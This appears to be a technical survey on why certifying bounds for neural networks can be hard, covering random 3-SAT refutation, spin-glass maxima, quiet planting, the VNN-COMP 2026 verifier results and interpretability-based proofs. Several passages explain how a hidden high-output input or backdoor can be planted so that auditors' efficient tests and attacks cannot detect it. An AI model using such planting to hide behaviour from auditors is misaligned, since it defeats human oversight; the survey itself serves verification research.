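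Many lower bounds still hold under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. If a polynomial-time translation turns 3-SAT formulas of size s into instances of another problem of size about $s^b$, the hypothesis rules out algorithms for that problem that run in time $2^{O(L^{1/b-\varepsilon})}$ on inputs of length L. Encoding a formula as a network with one ReLU unit per clause gives b = 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that no exact verifier handles all networks of size L in time $2^{O(L^{1-\varepsilon})}$, which is again a worst-case statement.

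### What changes for random formulas

At constant density, the new algorithm refutes random 3-SAT formulas in time $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The shortest resolution and SoS refutations of these formulas are exponentially long. For SoS, this is because the degree must be proportional to n, and a 2019 theorem of Atserias and Hakoniemi turns such a degree bound into a length bound. It follows, without any conjecture, that for large enough n the algorithm refutes these formulas in less time than it takes to write down the shortest proof in either system.

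The deduction extends to strong refutation. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* gives a $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$-time method for counting, for every j, the assignments that satisfy exactly j of m clauses. At 140 clauses per variable, this almost surely certifies that no assignment satisfies more than 92.5% of the clauses. For a denser formula with n variables, we can split the clauses into blocks of 140n clauses and treat each block separately.

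At higher densities the older methods are already faster. Their running times fall with the density Δ, while the new algorithm gains nothing from extra clauses. Leaving out constant factors in the exponent, the comparison is:

| Method | Time for random 3-SAT | Faster than the new algorithm when Δ is well above |
|---|---|---|
| Case analysis | $2^{O(n/\Delta)}$ | $(\log n)^{1/2}$ |
| Eigenvalue methods | $2^{O((n/\Delta^2)\log n)}$ | $(\log n)^{3/4}$ |

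With logarithms to base 2, $(\log n)^{1/2}$ is only about 18 and $(\log n)^{3/4}$ about 78, even for a formula with $10^{100}$ variables. So the new algorithm matters only in a narrow range of densities above the satisfiability threshold, and it does not change the spectral threshold.

The new running time does not contradict Feige's hypothesis, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm that took time $2^{n^{0.01}}$ on random formulas would be a major advance and would still be consistent with the hypothesis. The new running time is also compatible with Barak's stronger prediction that better certificates take time $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$.

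The events of autumn 2026 should lower our confidence in conjectures that specify a precise growth rate. The exponential time hypothesis and its strong version were both refuted. Aaronson reports that in October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams used an idea from an Anthropic model to refute two more conjectures. One was that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps, and the other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about $n^3$. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. All these conjectures had survived for decades, and in each case the proved improvement is tiny. Refuting Feige's hypothesis would take a much larger improvement, but decades without an algorithm are weaker evidence of hardness than they used to seem.

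None of the 40 groups of computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 7 has a title that mentions Feige's hypothesis, noisy parity equations or planted clique (finding a fully connected group hidden in a random graph). We can infer little from this. Noisy parity equations are a basis for cryptography, and Aaronson noticed that the release contained no cryptography. He had heard that the companies were quietly testing whether their latest models could break cryptographic systems, so they might not publish a successful attack right away.

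### A checklist for weighing a hardness claim

1. Write down the inputs and the required success rate. "Some networks are impossible to certify" and "most networks from this training process are impossible to certify" need different evidence, and NP-hardness supports only the first.
2. Find out whether the claim covers all algorithms or one method. If it covers one method, look for an algorithm outside it that solves a similar problem.
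3. Change the problem slightly. If a little noise turns an easy problem into one that nobody can solve, the claim for the noisy version may be sound, but it doesn't apply to exact data.
4. Check how much room the claim leaves. A conjecture that an exponent is exactly 2 fails if somebody reaches 1.9992, while a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists survives many improvements.
5. Put in the actual size of the problem. A subexponential algorithm may be useless for every input that fits on Earth, and a problem that is exponentially hard in theory may be easy at the size an auditor faces.
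6. Ask who has tried to disprove it, on which inputs, and whether they would publish a success. A thousand papers on satisfiable formulas say little about refuting unsatisfiable ones.
7. Look for predictions that somebody later confirmed by other means, as Khot did for Feige's approximation results.
8. Consider what happens if the claim is false. An auditor who gives up on a certificate because of a false conjecture has missed an opportunity. A developer who relies on the same conjecture to keep a backdoor or a key hidden could lose everything at once, and without notice.

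## Problems where the worst case can be found but not certified

In a random 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and many clauses per variable, a random assignment is nearly optimal. But when there are fewer than about $n^{3/2}$ clauses, no known polynomial-time algorithm can certify that every assignment violates at least one clause. The certification gap is the difference between a problem's true optimum and the best bound an efficient algorithm can certify. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) gives strong evidence of such a gap in a problem that a very simple neural network can represent.

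### A random quadratic form

Let W be a symmetric n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries, with variance 1/n off the diagonal and 2/n on it. An input x has n entries, each 1 or −1, and the task is to make

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\, x^T W x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

as large as possible. Physicists call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and think of the entries of x as spins in a disordered magnet. For large n the maximum is almost surely close to 1.526. Parisi conjectured a formula for this value in 1979, Talagrand proved it in 2006, and the digits come from evaluating the formula numerically.

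On a random input, f is close to 0, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. With n = 1,000, the largest value of f among a million random inputs would be only about 0.2. Using the signs of the entries of W's top eigenvector as the input gives about 1.273.

The eigenvalue certificate gives an upper bound on f. Since $\|x\|^2 = n$ for every input, f(x) is at most the largest eigenvalue of W, which is about 2.

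### How search reaches the maximum

Montanari's *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2018) closed the gap between 1.273 and 1.526 with an algorithm that temporarily lets the entries of x be real numbers. In each round, the algorithm multiplies a vector by W, corrects for earlier uses of W, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and changes each entry of x slightly. At the end, it rounds the entries to 1 or −1. For any fixed ε, it gets within a fraction ε of the maximum in a number of steps proportional to $n^2$.

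The proof relied on an assumption that physicists call full replica symmetry breaking. Under this assumption, there are pairs of nearly optimal inputs at every overlap between 0 and 1. The overlap of two inputs is the average product of their corresponding entries, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they agree in half their places. Intuitively, a search can then improve an input through small changes, without jumping across a gap.

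This assumption was proved in 2026. Lopatto (2026), in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved the form that Montanari used. Chen (2026), in *FRSB in the SK spin glass*, proved the form that concerns the maximum directly, with arguments that ChatGPT 5.6 wrote. Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, reduced the work to order $n^2/\varepsilon$, not counting some fixed functions that are the same for every W. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK–model ground state free energy* (2025) reports a practical result equivalent to about 1.52 on the scale used here.

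### Hiding a good input

Bandeira and colleagues argue that no polynomial-time certificate can improve on 2 by any fixed amount. They use quiet planting, which means hiding a solution in a random instance so that no efficient test tells it from an ordinary one. Suppose somebody claims to have an efficient certifier that usually proves f(x) ≤ 1.7. With n = 1,000, the argument against it goes as follows:

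1. Draw an ordinary W and keep its eigenvalues. The 40 largest average about 1.8.
2. Pick a secret ±1 input x at random. Choose new eigenvectors that are random except that x lies almost entirely in the span of the top 40. Then f(x) is close to 1.8.
3. Run the certifier on both kinds of matrix. On ordinary matrices it usually outputs at most 1.7. On the altered ones it must output nearly 1.8 or more, because its bounds are never wrong.
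4. Comparing the output with 1.75 therefore tells the two kinds apart. If no efficient test can do that, the certifier can't exist.

Hiding x by choosing new eigenvectors for W leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. The only evidence is that the other 960 eigenvectors are all nearly orthogonal to one ±1 vector. The more obvious method, adding $1.8\,xx^T/n$ to W, is easy to notice because it pushes the largest eigenvalue from 2 to about 2.36.

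Detecting this trace is essentially the known statistical problem of deciding whether N random vectors are all nearly orthogonal to some hidden direction. An eigenvalue test succeeds when N is somewhat larger than n, but here N is only 960. Bandeira and colleagues proved that when N is too small for the eigenvalue test to work, no polynomial of degree well below n/log n can reliably detect the hidden direction. Extending this result to all efficient algorithms requires a form of the low-degree conjecture, which has known exceptions.

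### Which direction is proved

Bandeira and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that an efficient certifier gives an efficient detector. So if detection is hard, certification is hard too, but no one has proved that detection is hard.

The converse is that whenever certification is hard, some quiet planting explains why. *Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?* (2023) proves this only for low-degree polynomials. If no polynomial of degree D can refute a property on random instances, then there is a distribution of instances that have the property and that polynomials of degree D can't reliably distinguish from ordinary ones. The proof uses the min-max theorem from game theory and doesn't construct the distribution. For coloring a random graph on n points, the best explicit planting in the paper needs more than about $n^{2/3}$ colors, although refutation probably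 becomes hard at about $\sqrt n$.

Other evidence needs no conjecture. Ghosh, Jeronimo and colleagues (2020), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes*, proved that for some constant δ > 0, SoS of degree $n^\delta$ almost surely can't certify any fixed value below 2. Their proof goes through a hidden-direction problem that lattice reduction solves from exact data even where SoS fails, so the result would not be very convincing on its own. But lattice reduction fails when the data are noisy, and quiet planting allows noise because x only needs to lie *almost* in the top eigenspace.

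The argument also covers convex relaxations, which replace the ±1 inputs with a larger set that is easier to optimize over. The optimum over the larger set is an upper bound on the true maximum, so a relaxation certifies a bound. If the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time relaxation gives a bound below 2. Bandeira and colleagues suggest that this is why solving a relaxation and rounding the result seems to be a poor way to find good inputs here, while Montanari's method succeeds.

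### A network of squaring units

A squaring unit outputs the square of a weighted sum of its inputs. Two of them can multiply two numbers:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2.$$

In general, if W has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and unit eigenvectors $v_i$, then

$$\frac1n\, x^T W x = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\lambda_i}{n}\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

The right-hand side is a network with one hidden layer of n squaring units. The entries of $v_i$ are the weights into unit i, and $\lambda_i/n$ is the weight out of it. Conversely, any network of this type, with weights $w_j$ into unit j and $a_j$ out of it, computes the quadratic form with matrix $\sum_j a_j w_j w_j^T$. Bounding the output of such a network over all ±1 inputs is therefore exactly the problem above.

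The hardness result covers networks whose combined matrix is Gaussian, which nobody would expect training to produce. There seem to be no comparable results for ReLU networks with dense random weights. The random ReLU networks for which Feige's hypothesis implies hardness are sparse, with only three inputs per unit.

### What an auditor can prove

Suppose a network of squaring units has 1,000 inputs and random weights of this kind, and that an output above some limit would be dangerous. The auditor's best attack climbs to about 1.526 and stops improving, while the eigenvalue certificate gives 2. What the auditor can prove depends on the limit:

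| Safety limit | Does the network meet it? | What the auditor can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | no | the attack finds an input that exceeds it |
| 1.7 | yes | nothing, if the conjecture holds |
| 2.1 | yes | the largest eigenvalue is below it |

An auditor who drew the weights personally can be almost certain that no input pushes the output above a limit of 1.7. For any given input, the chance of drawing weights that do so is at most about $e^{-722}$. There are $2^{1000}$ inputs, or about $e^{693}$, so the chance that any of them produces an output above the limit is below one in a trillion. As with random formulas, this doesn't help if somebody else may have supplied a network with a hidden input that produces 1.8.

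Running more attacks wouldn't help either. Ordinary networks have no input above 1.7, so an efficient attack that reliably found the hidden input in planted networks would also distinguish them from ordinary ones. If no efficient test can do this, no efficient attack can reliably find the hidden input, and the auditor will see attacks fail to exceed 1.7 on both kinds of network.

If the developer can still change the network, multiplying every output weight by 0.85 lowers the largest eigenvalue to 1.7, which makes the limit certifiable. The true maximum also falls, to about 1.3. Because of this gap between the certifiable bound and the true maximum, the network can use only about three quarters of the permitted range.

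### Cuts in random graphs

A cut splits the points of a graph into two groups, and its value is the fraction of edges that run between the groups. In a d-regular graph every point has d edges. Hoffman's eigenvalue bound limits the value of every cut to

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{|\lambda_{\min}|}{d}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix. In a large random d-regular graph this eigenvalue is close to $-2\sqrt{d-1}$, so the bound is 0.971 for d = 3 and 0.933 for d = 4. The true maximum is at most 0.925 and 0.869, respectively.

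Kunisky and Yu (2024), in *Computational hardness of detecting graph lifts and certifying lift-monotone properties*, plant large cuts by enlarging a small graph. They replace each point with m copies and each edge with a random one-to-one matching between the copies of its two ends. Given a cut of the small graph, putting every copy on the same side as its original point cuts the same fraction of edges in the large graph.

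The large graph also inherits the small graph's eigenvalues, which could reveal the planting. To prevent this, the small graph must be a Ramanujan graph, meaning that all its eigenvalues other than d lie between $-2\sqrt{d-1}$ and $2\sqrt{d-1}$, the normal range for a random graph. Kunisky and Yu conjecture that, after a small fraction of the edges is changed at random, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell the result from an ordinary random graph. They proved this only for one family of semidefinite programs.

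If the conjecture is true, a single small Ramanujan graph with a large cut limits how tight an upper bound any efficient algorithm can certify for the maximum cut of random graphs of the same degree. *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (2020) used an earlier version of the method that worked with only a narrow class of small graphs. According to Kunisky and Yu, for d = 3 that version ruled out only certifying an upper bound of 0.67, which is impossible anyway because the true maximum is at least 0.90.

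In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a search program, to look for better small graphs. Computing the largest cut of each candidate would have been too slow, so the program searched for a graph and a large cut of it at the same time. The new graphs had up to 163 points, compared with at most 12 in Kunisky and Yu's. For d = 4, the new graph has a cut with 113/124 of the edges, which raises the limit on certificates from 0.875 to 0.911. For d = 3, the limit stayed at 0.944.

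Nagda and colleagues also found better certificates through mathematical analysis, without AlphaEvolve. They apply the eigenvalue bound to powers of the adjacency matrix, which count longer walks in the graph. A linear program then finds the largest cut consistent with these bounds, based on how a cut can look around a typical point. The table also gives their results for independent sets (sets of points with no edges between them) as fractions of all points.

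| Quantity | True maximum | No efficient certificate below (if the conjecture holds) | Best certificate | Hoffman's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, d = 3 | 0.906–0.925 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| Cut, d = 4 | 0.833–0.869 | 0.911 | 0.916 | 0.933 |
| Independent set, d = 3 | 0.445–0.451 | 0.472 | 0.476 | 0.485 |
| Independent set, d = 4 | 0.404–0.412 | 0.453 | 0.457 | 0.464 |

If the conjecture holds, better algorithms could lower the certified value for cuts with d = 4 by at most 0.005, leaving a permanent gap of at least 0.042. Plain eigenvalue bounds are not optimal here, unlike in the Gaussian problem, so the simplest certificate is not always the best one.

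### Matrices for compressed sensing

Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from relatively few measurements when most of the signal's entries are zero. It works if the measurement matrix has the restricted isometry property, which means that multiplying any vector with at most k nonzero entries by the matrix changes the vector's squared length by at most a fixed fraction, such as one half. A suitably scaled Gaussian matrix with m rows and n columns almost surely has this property for k up to m/log n, ignoring constant factors.

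A simple way to certify the property is to check that all columns have length close to 1 and that every two are nearly orthogonal. The largest dot product between two columns is around $\sqrt{(\log n)/m}$, and with k nonzero entries up to k such errors can add up, so the check works only for k up to about $\sqrt{m/\log n}$. With a million rows and two million columns, a random matrix almost surely has the property for k = 2,000, but the check certifies it only up to about k = 65. In 2020 Ding, Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira gave low-degree evidence that no polynomial-time certificate works for k far beyond $\sqrt m$, so an engineer probably can't prove that a random matrix has the property at larger k, even when it almost certainly does.

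### Collisions that seem hard to find

For the quadratic network, the attack gives the right answer and the certificate is too pessimistic. In other random networks, bad inputs exist but attacks miss them. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer network with random weights, N inputs of ±1 and P outputs of ±1. Each output is a square wave, so it alternates between 1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. A collision is a pair of different inputs that produce the same P outputs.

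If P is smaller than N, there are more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist. With N = 1,000 and P = 500, an output pattern has $2^{500}$ inputs on average. The claim "no two inputs collide" is then false, but finding a counterexample may be infeasible. For one setting of the wave's period, the best attack Benedetti and colleagues tried was a message-passing algorithm, which found collisions only up to P/N ≈ 0.15.

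They attribute the difficulty to an overlap gap, the opposite of how good inputs are arranged in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. Above a certain value of P/N, there is no group of, say, five collisions in which every pair has a certain intermediate degree of similarity. Stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the weights change slightly, provably fail on problems with such gaps.

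The explanation doesn't rule out a better attack for P/N between 0.15 and 0.9, because the estimated gap in the setting of the experiment begins only at P/N ≈ 0.9. Even where there is a gap, an unstable algorithm could succeed, as Gaussian elimination does on parity equations. The gap also doesn't protect against collisions between nearly identical inputs. Benedetti and colleagues exclude these by first passing the input through an error-correcting code, which keeps any two inputs to the network far apart.

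Faster oscillation seems to make such networks harder to attack. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) studied the task of finding a ±1 vector that produces a given random output in *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*. As the wave's period shrinks to zero, solutions exist for P/N up to 1, but an overlap gap appears at every ratio above zero.

An auditor of either kind of network would see attacks stall and would have no certificate. The attacks on the quadratic network have stalled at the true maximum, while those on the square-wave network have missed an enormous number of collisions. We can tell these cases apart only because Parisi's formula gives the quadratic network's maximum and a counting argument proves that the square-wave network has collisions. An auditor of a trained network usually has no comparable formula or proof.

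## What verifiers can certify about trained networks

For many small trained networks, a verifier can determine within minutes whether attacks have missed a counterexample, so an auditor doesn't need a formula from physics. The verifier bounds the network's output over all allowed inputs and splits on ReLU units only if these bounds are too loose to prove the claim.

### Pushing bounds through the layers

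Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least compute, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. It loses precision because it treats the units in a layer as independent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One unit computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another $x_1 - x_2$, so each lies between −2 and 2. Their sum is $2x_1$, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of −4 and 4.

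A method called CROWN keeps track of such cancellations by using linear functions as bounds. If the weighted sum z of a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the unit's outputs at l and u. CROWN starts at the network's output and substitutes these bounds layer by layer until it reaches the input. The result is a linear function of the input, and its maximum over a box is easy to compute. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ to make the final bound as tight as possible.

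The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds case splits on ReLU units whose sign is undecided. It builds each case's sign restriction into the bound computation, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for each case, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x) - \max(0,\, x - \tfrac12).$$

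The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 1/2 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and then stays there. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6.

With intervals, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so the bound is 1. With linear bounds, the first unit outputs at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second at least $\lambda(x - \tfrac12)$, which gives

$$f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \lambda\left(x - \tfrac12\right).$$

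At λ = 1/2, the right-hand side is 3/4 for every x. No other slope gives a better bound, because the right-hand side is 3/4 at x = 1/2 for every λ. The claim remains unproved because the relaxation allows the first unit to output 3/4 at x = 1/2, where its actual output is 1/2.

The verifier then splits on the first unit. If x is negative, both units output 0. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x, so f(x) is at most $x - \lambda(x - \tfrac12)$, which equals 1/2 at λ = 1. In both cases f(x) is below 0.6, so one split proves the claim.

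### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in an international competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The average time limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

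The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, using one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. It proved 1,982 claims, found counterexamples to 1,182, and gave one wrong answer. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
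| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100–35,000 | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |

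These fractions don't show how often verification succeeds on questions that an auditor would ask. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks and left out the questions that plain linear bounds can answer, but some of the VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change. The collision avoidance benchmark is a better sign of progress because it has kept the same networks since 2017. The original verifier took from seconds to days per question and never finished some.

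Four tools solved all of the random 3-SAT formulas, which is consistent with the exponential lower bounds for case analysis. The bounds only establish that the work grows exponentially, and good case analysis is still fast on these formulas because they have at most 100 variables. The weaker tools' results show how much harder it is to rule out a solution than to find one. Two of these tools found solutions to all 50 satisfiable formulas but couldn't certify any of the 50 unsatisfiable ones.

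Another benchmark contains networks with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. A baseline tool that follows gradients and never splits found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Hiding a counterexample from gradient attacks is therefore much easier than hiding it from every efficient method, as quiet planting requires.

Tools in the competition don't have to output evidence that a second program can check, so most of their proofs are not certificates in the strict sense. The true answer is usually unknown, so a tool that wrongly reports "the claim holds" loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, but it also made ten wrong claims on other benchmarks, so its result needs checking. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal.

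### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, many fast verifiers used relaxations without splitting. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of them were versions of one scheme, which replaces each nonlinear unit with a convex region containing its true graph. For a ReLU unit, the smallest such region is a triangle. No method in the family can give a tighter bound than these triangles, which give 3/4 in the example above.

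Salman and colleagues then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible bounds of this kind for networks trained on standard image datasets. These were only slightly better than the bounds from faster methods. The smallest image change that let an attack succeed was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxation could prove harmless. Weak attacks couldn't explain all of this gap, because a substantial gap remained even where an exact verifier gave the true answer.

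*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame this limit with a tighter relaxation that still handles one unit at a time. Other researchers relaxed several units jointly. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that joint relaxation can't give exact bounds for every network either, even when it covers all the units of a layer together.

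In an example from Mao and colleagues, the first layer maps the allowed inputs to a set that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 on that set but 0 at the midpoint. Any convex region that contains the two points also contains the midpoint. They show that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove the problem.

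Splitting into cases removes the relaxation barrier, because the region for each case can be convex without covering the points in between. Current verifiers do this, though it takes more time. The barrier therefore limits only one way of computing bounds, whereas the conjectured limit for random quadratic forms would apply to every efficient algorithm.

### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

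A developer can also train the network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the program bounds the network's outputs over all small changes to each training image and penalizes the network according to the worst output those bounds allow. This favors weights that give correct answers and keep the bounds tight. The bounds are usually intervals because these take little computation, but training on them alone greatly reduces accuracy. One common method, MTL-IBP, combines the penalty with the ordinary loss on attacked images.

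*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves that the answer is right and stays right under every allowed change. Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A change of 2/255 lets each color value move by up to two of its 255 steps.

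| Network | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Seven-layer, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Seven-layer | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Seven-layer, wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of these images correctly, so certifiability substantially reduces accuracy even at 2/255, a change most people wouldn't notice. At 8/255, methods that limit how quickly a network's output can change do better than this kind of training, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

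The first two rows show that certified accuracy can understate robustness. For each network, about 11% of the images are correctly classified but have a known counterexample. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy because the verifier ran out of time on twice as many images. If all the undecided images were safe, the wide network would score 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%.

### Proofs based on understanding the network

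Verifiers like α,β-CROWN can work without knowledge of the algorithm a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding the algorithm makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each number in the sequence gets. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to run them all, and the transformers were right on 99.92% of them on average.

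Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the attention head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size, and that the head copies the number it attends to. They also proved that a transformer of this kind is right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others. Their first shortcut checks only these simpler sequences, which reduces the number of cases from order $64^4$ to order $64^3$.

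Shorter proofs rely more heavily on the interpretation. For example, they group all sufficiently small numbers together and check only the worst case. If the model passes, the proof counts the whole group as correct, and otherwise as wrong.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
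| Also group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length, the guarantees were tighter for models that matched the interpretation more closely.

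These theorems concern average accuracy, so they don't establish that a property holds for every input. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, any of which could be the one an attacker wants. But the same approach, replacing a long check with an argument about how the network works, could in principle be used to audit every input.

An accumulation of small errors prevented still shorter proofs. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and the product is close to a very simple matrix. Replacing each factor with a simple approximation leaves a small remainder. Unless the proof establishes how these remainders combine, it has to allow for the worst combination, which is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The guaranteed accuracy then falls to almost nothing.

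Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If they are right, some true statements about trained networks have no short proofs, as is the case for random formulas. Their conjecture is based on small experiments, and no theorem connects the two cases.

Later work has improved the proofs but has not extended them to large models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained on a task from abstract algebra and found that a better interpretation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. Researchers still had to write each proof by hand.

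*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this step with a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activations in many layers of a network using one shared list of features. Its main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The bounds are useful for a single layer but vacuous for the whole model, partly because the proof multiplies the error from each layer by the most that the next layer could amplify it.

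### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the competition's main track, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion, about 7,000 times as many. The gap is wider for transformers, because those in the competition's vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters. The winner left 77 of that benchmark's 200 questions unsettled.

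Some of this gap is due to hardware. Verifiers usually keep the weights and the coefficients of their bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two GPUs, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

More hardware alone doesn't fix bounds that loosen with depth. In another experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of linear bounds for some inner layers. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one, whereas large language models have dozens of layers.

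The properties that verifiers prove also differ from those an audit of a language model would need. For image classifiers, verifiers prove that small changes to one chosen photograph don't alter the label. They can prove claims about every possible state when the input has only a few dimensions. In one competition benchmark, verifiers had to determine whether safety conditions for simple control systems hold everywhere in a bounded region with two to six dimensions, and the winner settled all 12 questions. An audit of a language model would have to cover all prompts up to some length, and it would need an exact definition of a harmful answer.

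One competition benchmark concerns text, including whether a system recognizes that a user is asking if it is a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only a 4,000-parameter classifier that takes this vector as input. For each sentence, the classifier must give the right answer throughout a box that contains the vectors of several rewordings. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and disproved the rest. However, a counterexample can be any point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces that vector. The proofs also don't cover rewordings whose vectors lie outside the box.

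Some researchers work on parts of language models instead. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all inputs in a small neighborhood of a given one. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces parts of a 1.1-billion-parameter language model with simpler components and bounds the resulting error. The bound for the whole model relies on errors measured on recorded inputs and on an assumption about how much each part can amplify them. The paper does not claim a guarantee for all inputs.

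### Refutation hardness or loose bounds?

A verifier may fail to prove a claim about a trained network because the claim resembles a random formula, which no known method can refute efficiently. The claim may instead have a manageable proof that the verifier misses because its bounds are too loose or its hardware is too limited. Most of the evidence so far fits the second explanation.

The collision avoidance networks haven't changed since 2017, but verification questions about them that once took days now take less than two minutes. In the same period, nobody has lowered the number of clauses at which polynomial-time algorithms refute random 3-SAT. How a network is trained also greatly affects verification time. Salman and colleagues noted that an exact verifier was fast on networks trained for tight bounds and much slower on normally trained ones.

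The ReluSplitter benchmark provides more direct evidence that at least part of the difficulty comes from how a network computes its function. It rewrites a network so that more units can switch between active and inactive, without changing the function. The rewritten network is harder to verify. The two best tools settled all 120 questions in this benchmark, while the third-placed tool settled 78%.

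The remaining failures are harder to interpret. In a benchmark of 60 difficult questions about networks with certified training, the winning verifier left 22 unsettled. The benchmark's designer had chosen 18 of the 60 because α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle them within 1,000 seconds. A run that times out looks the same whether the claim is false, true with a proof that better splitting would find, or true with no short proof.

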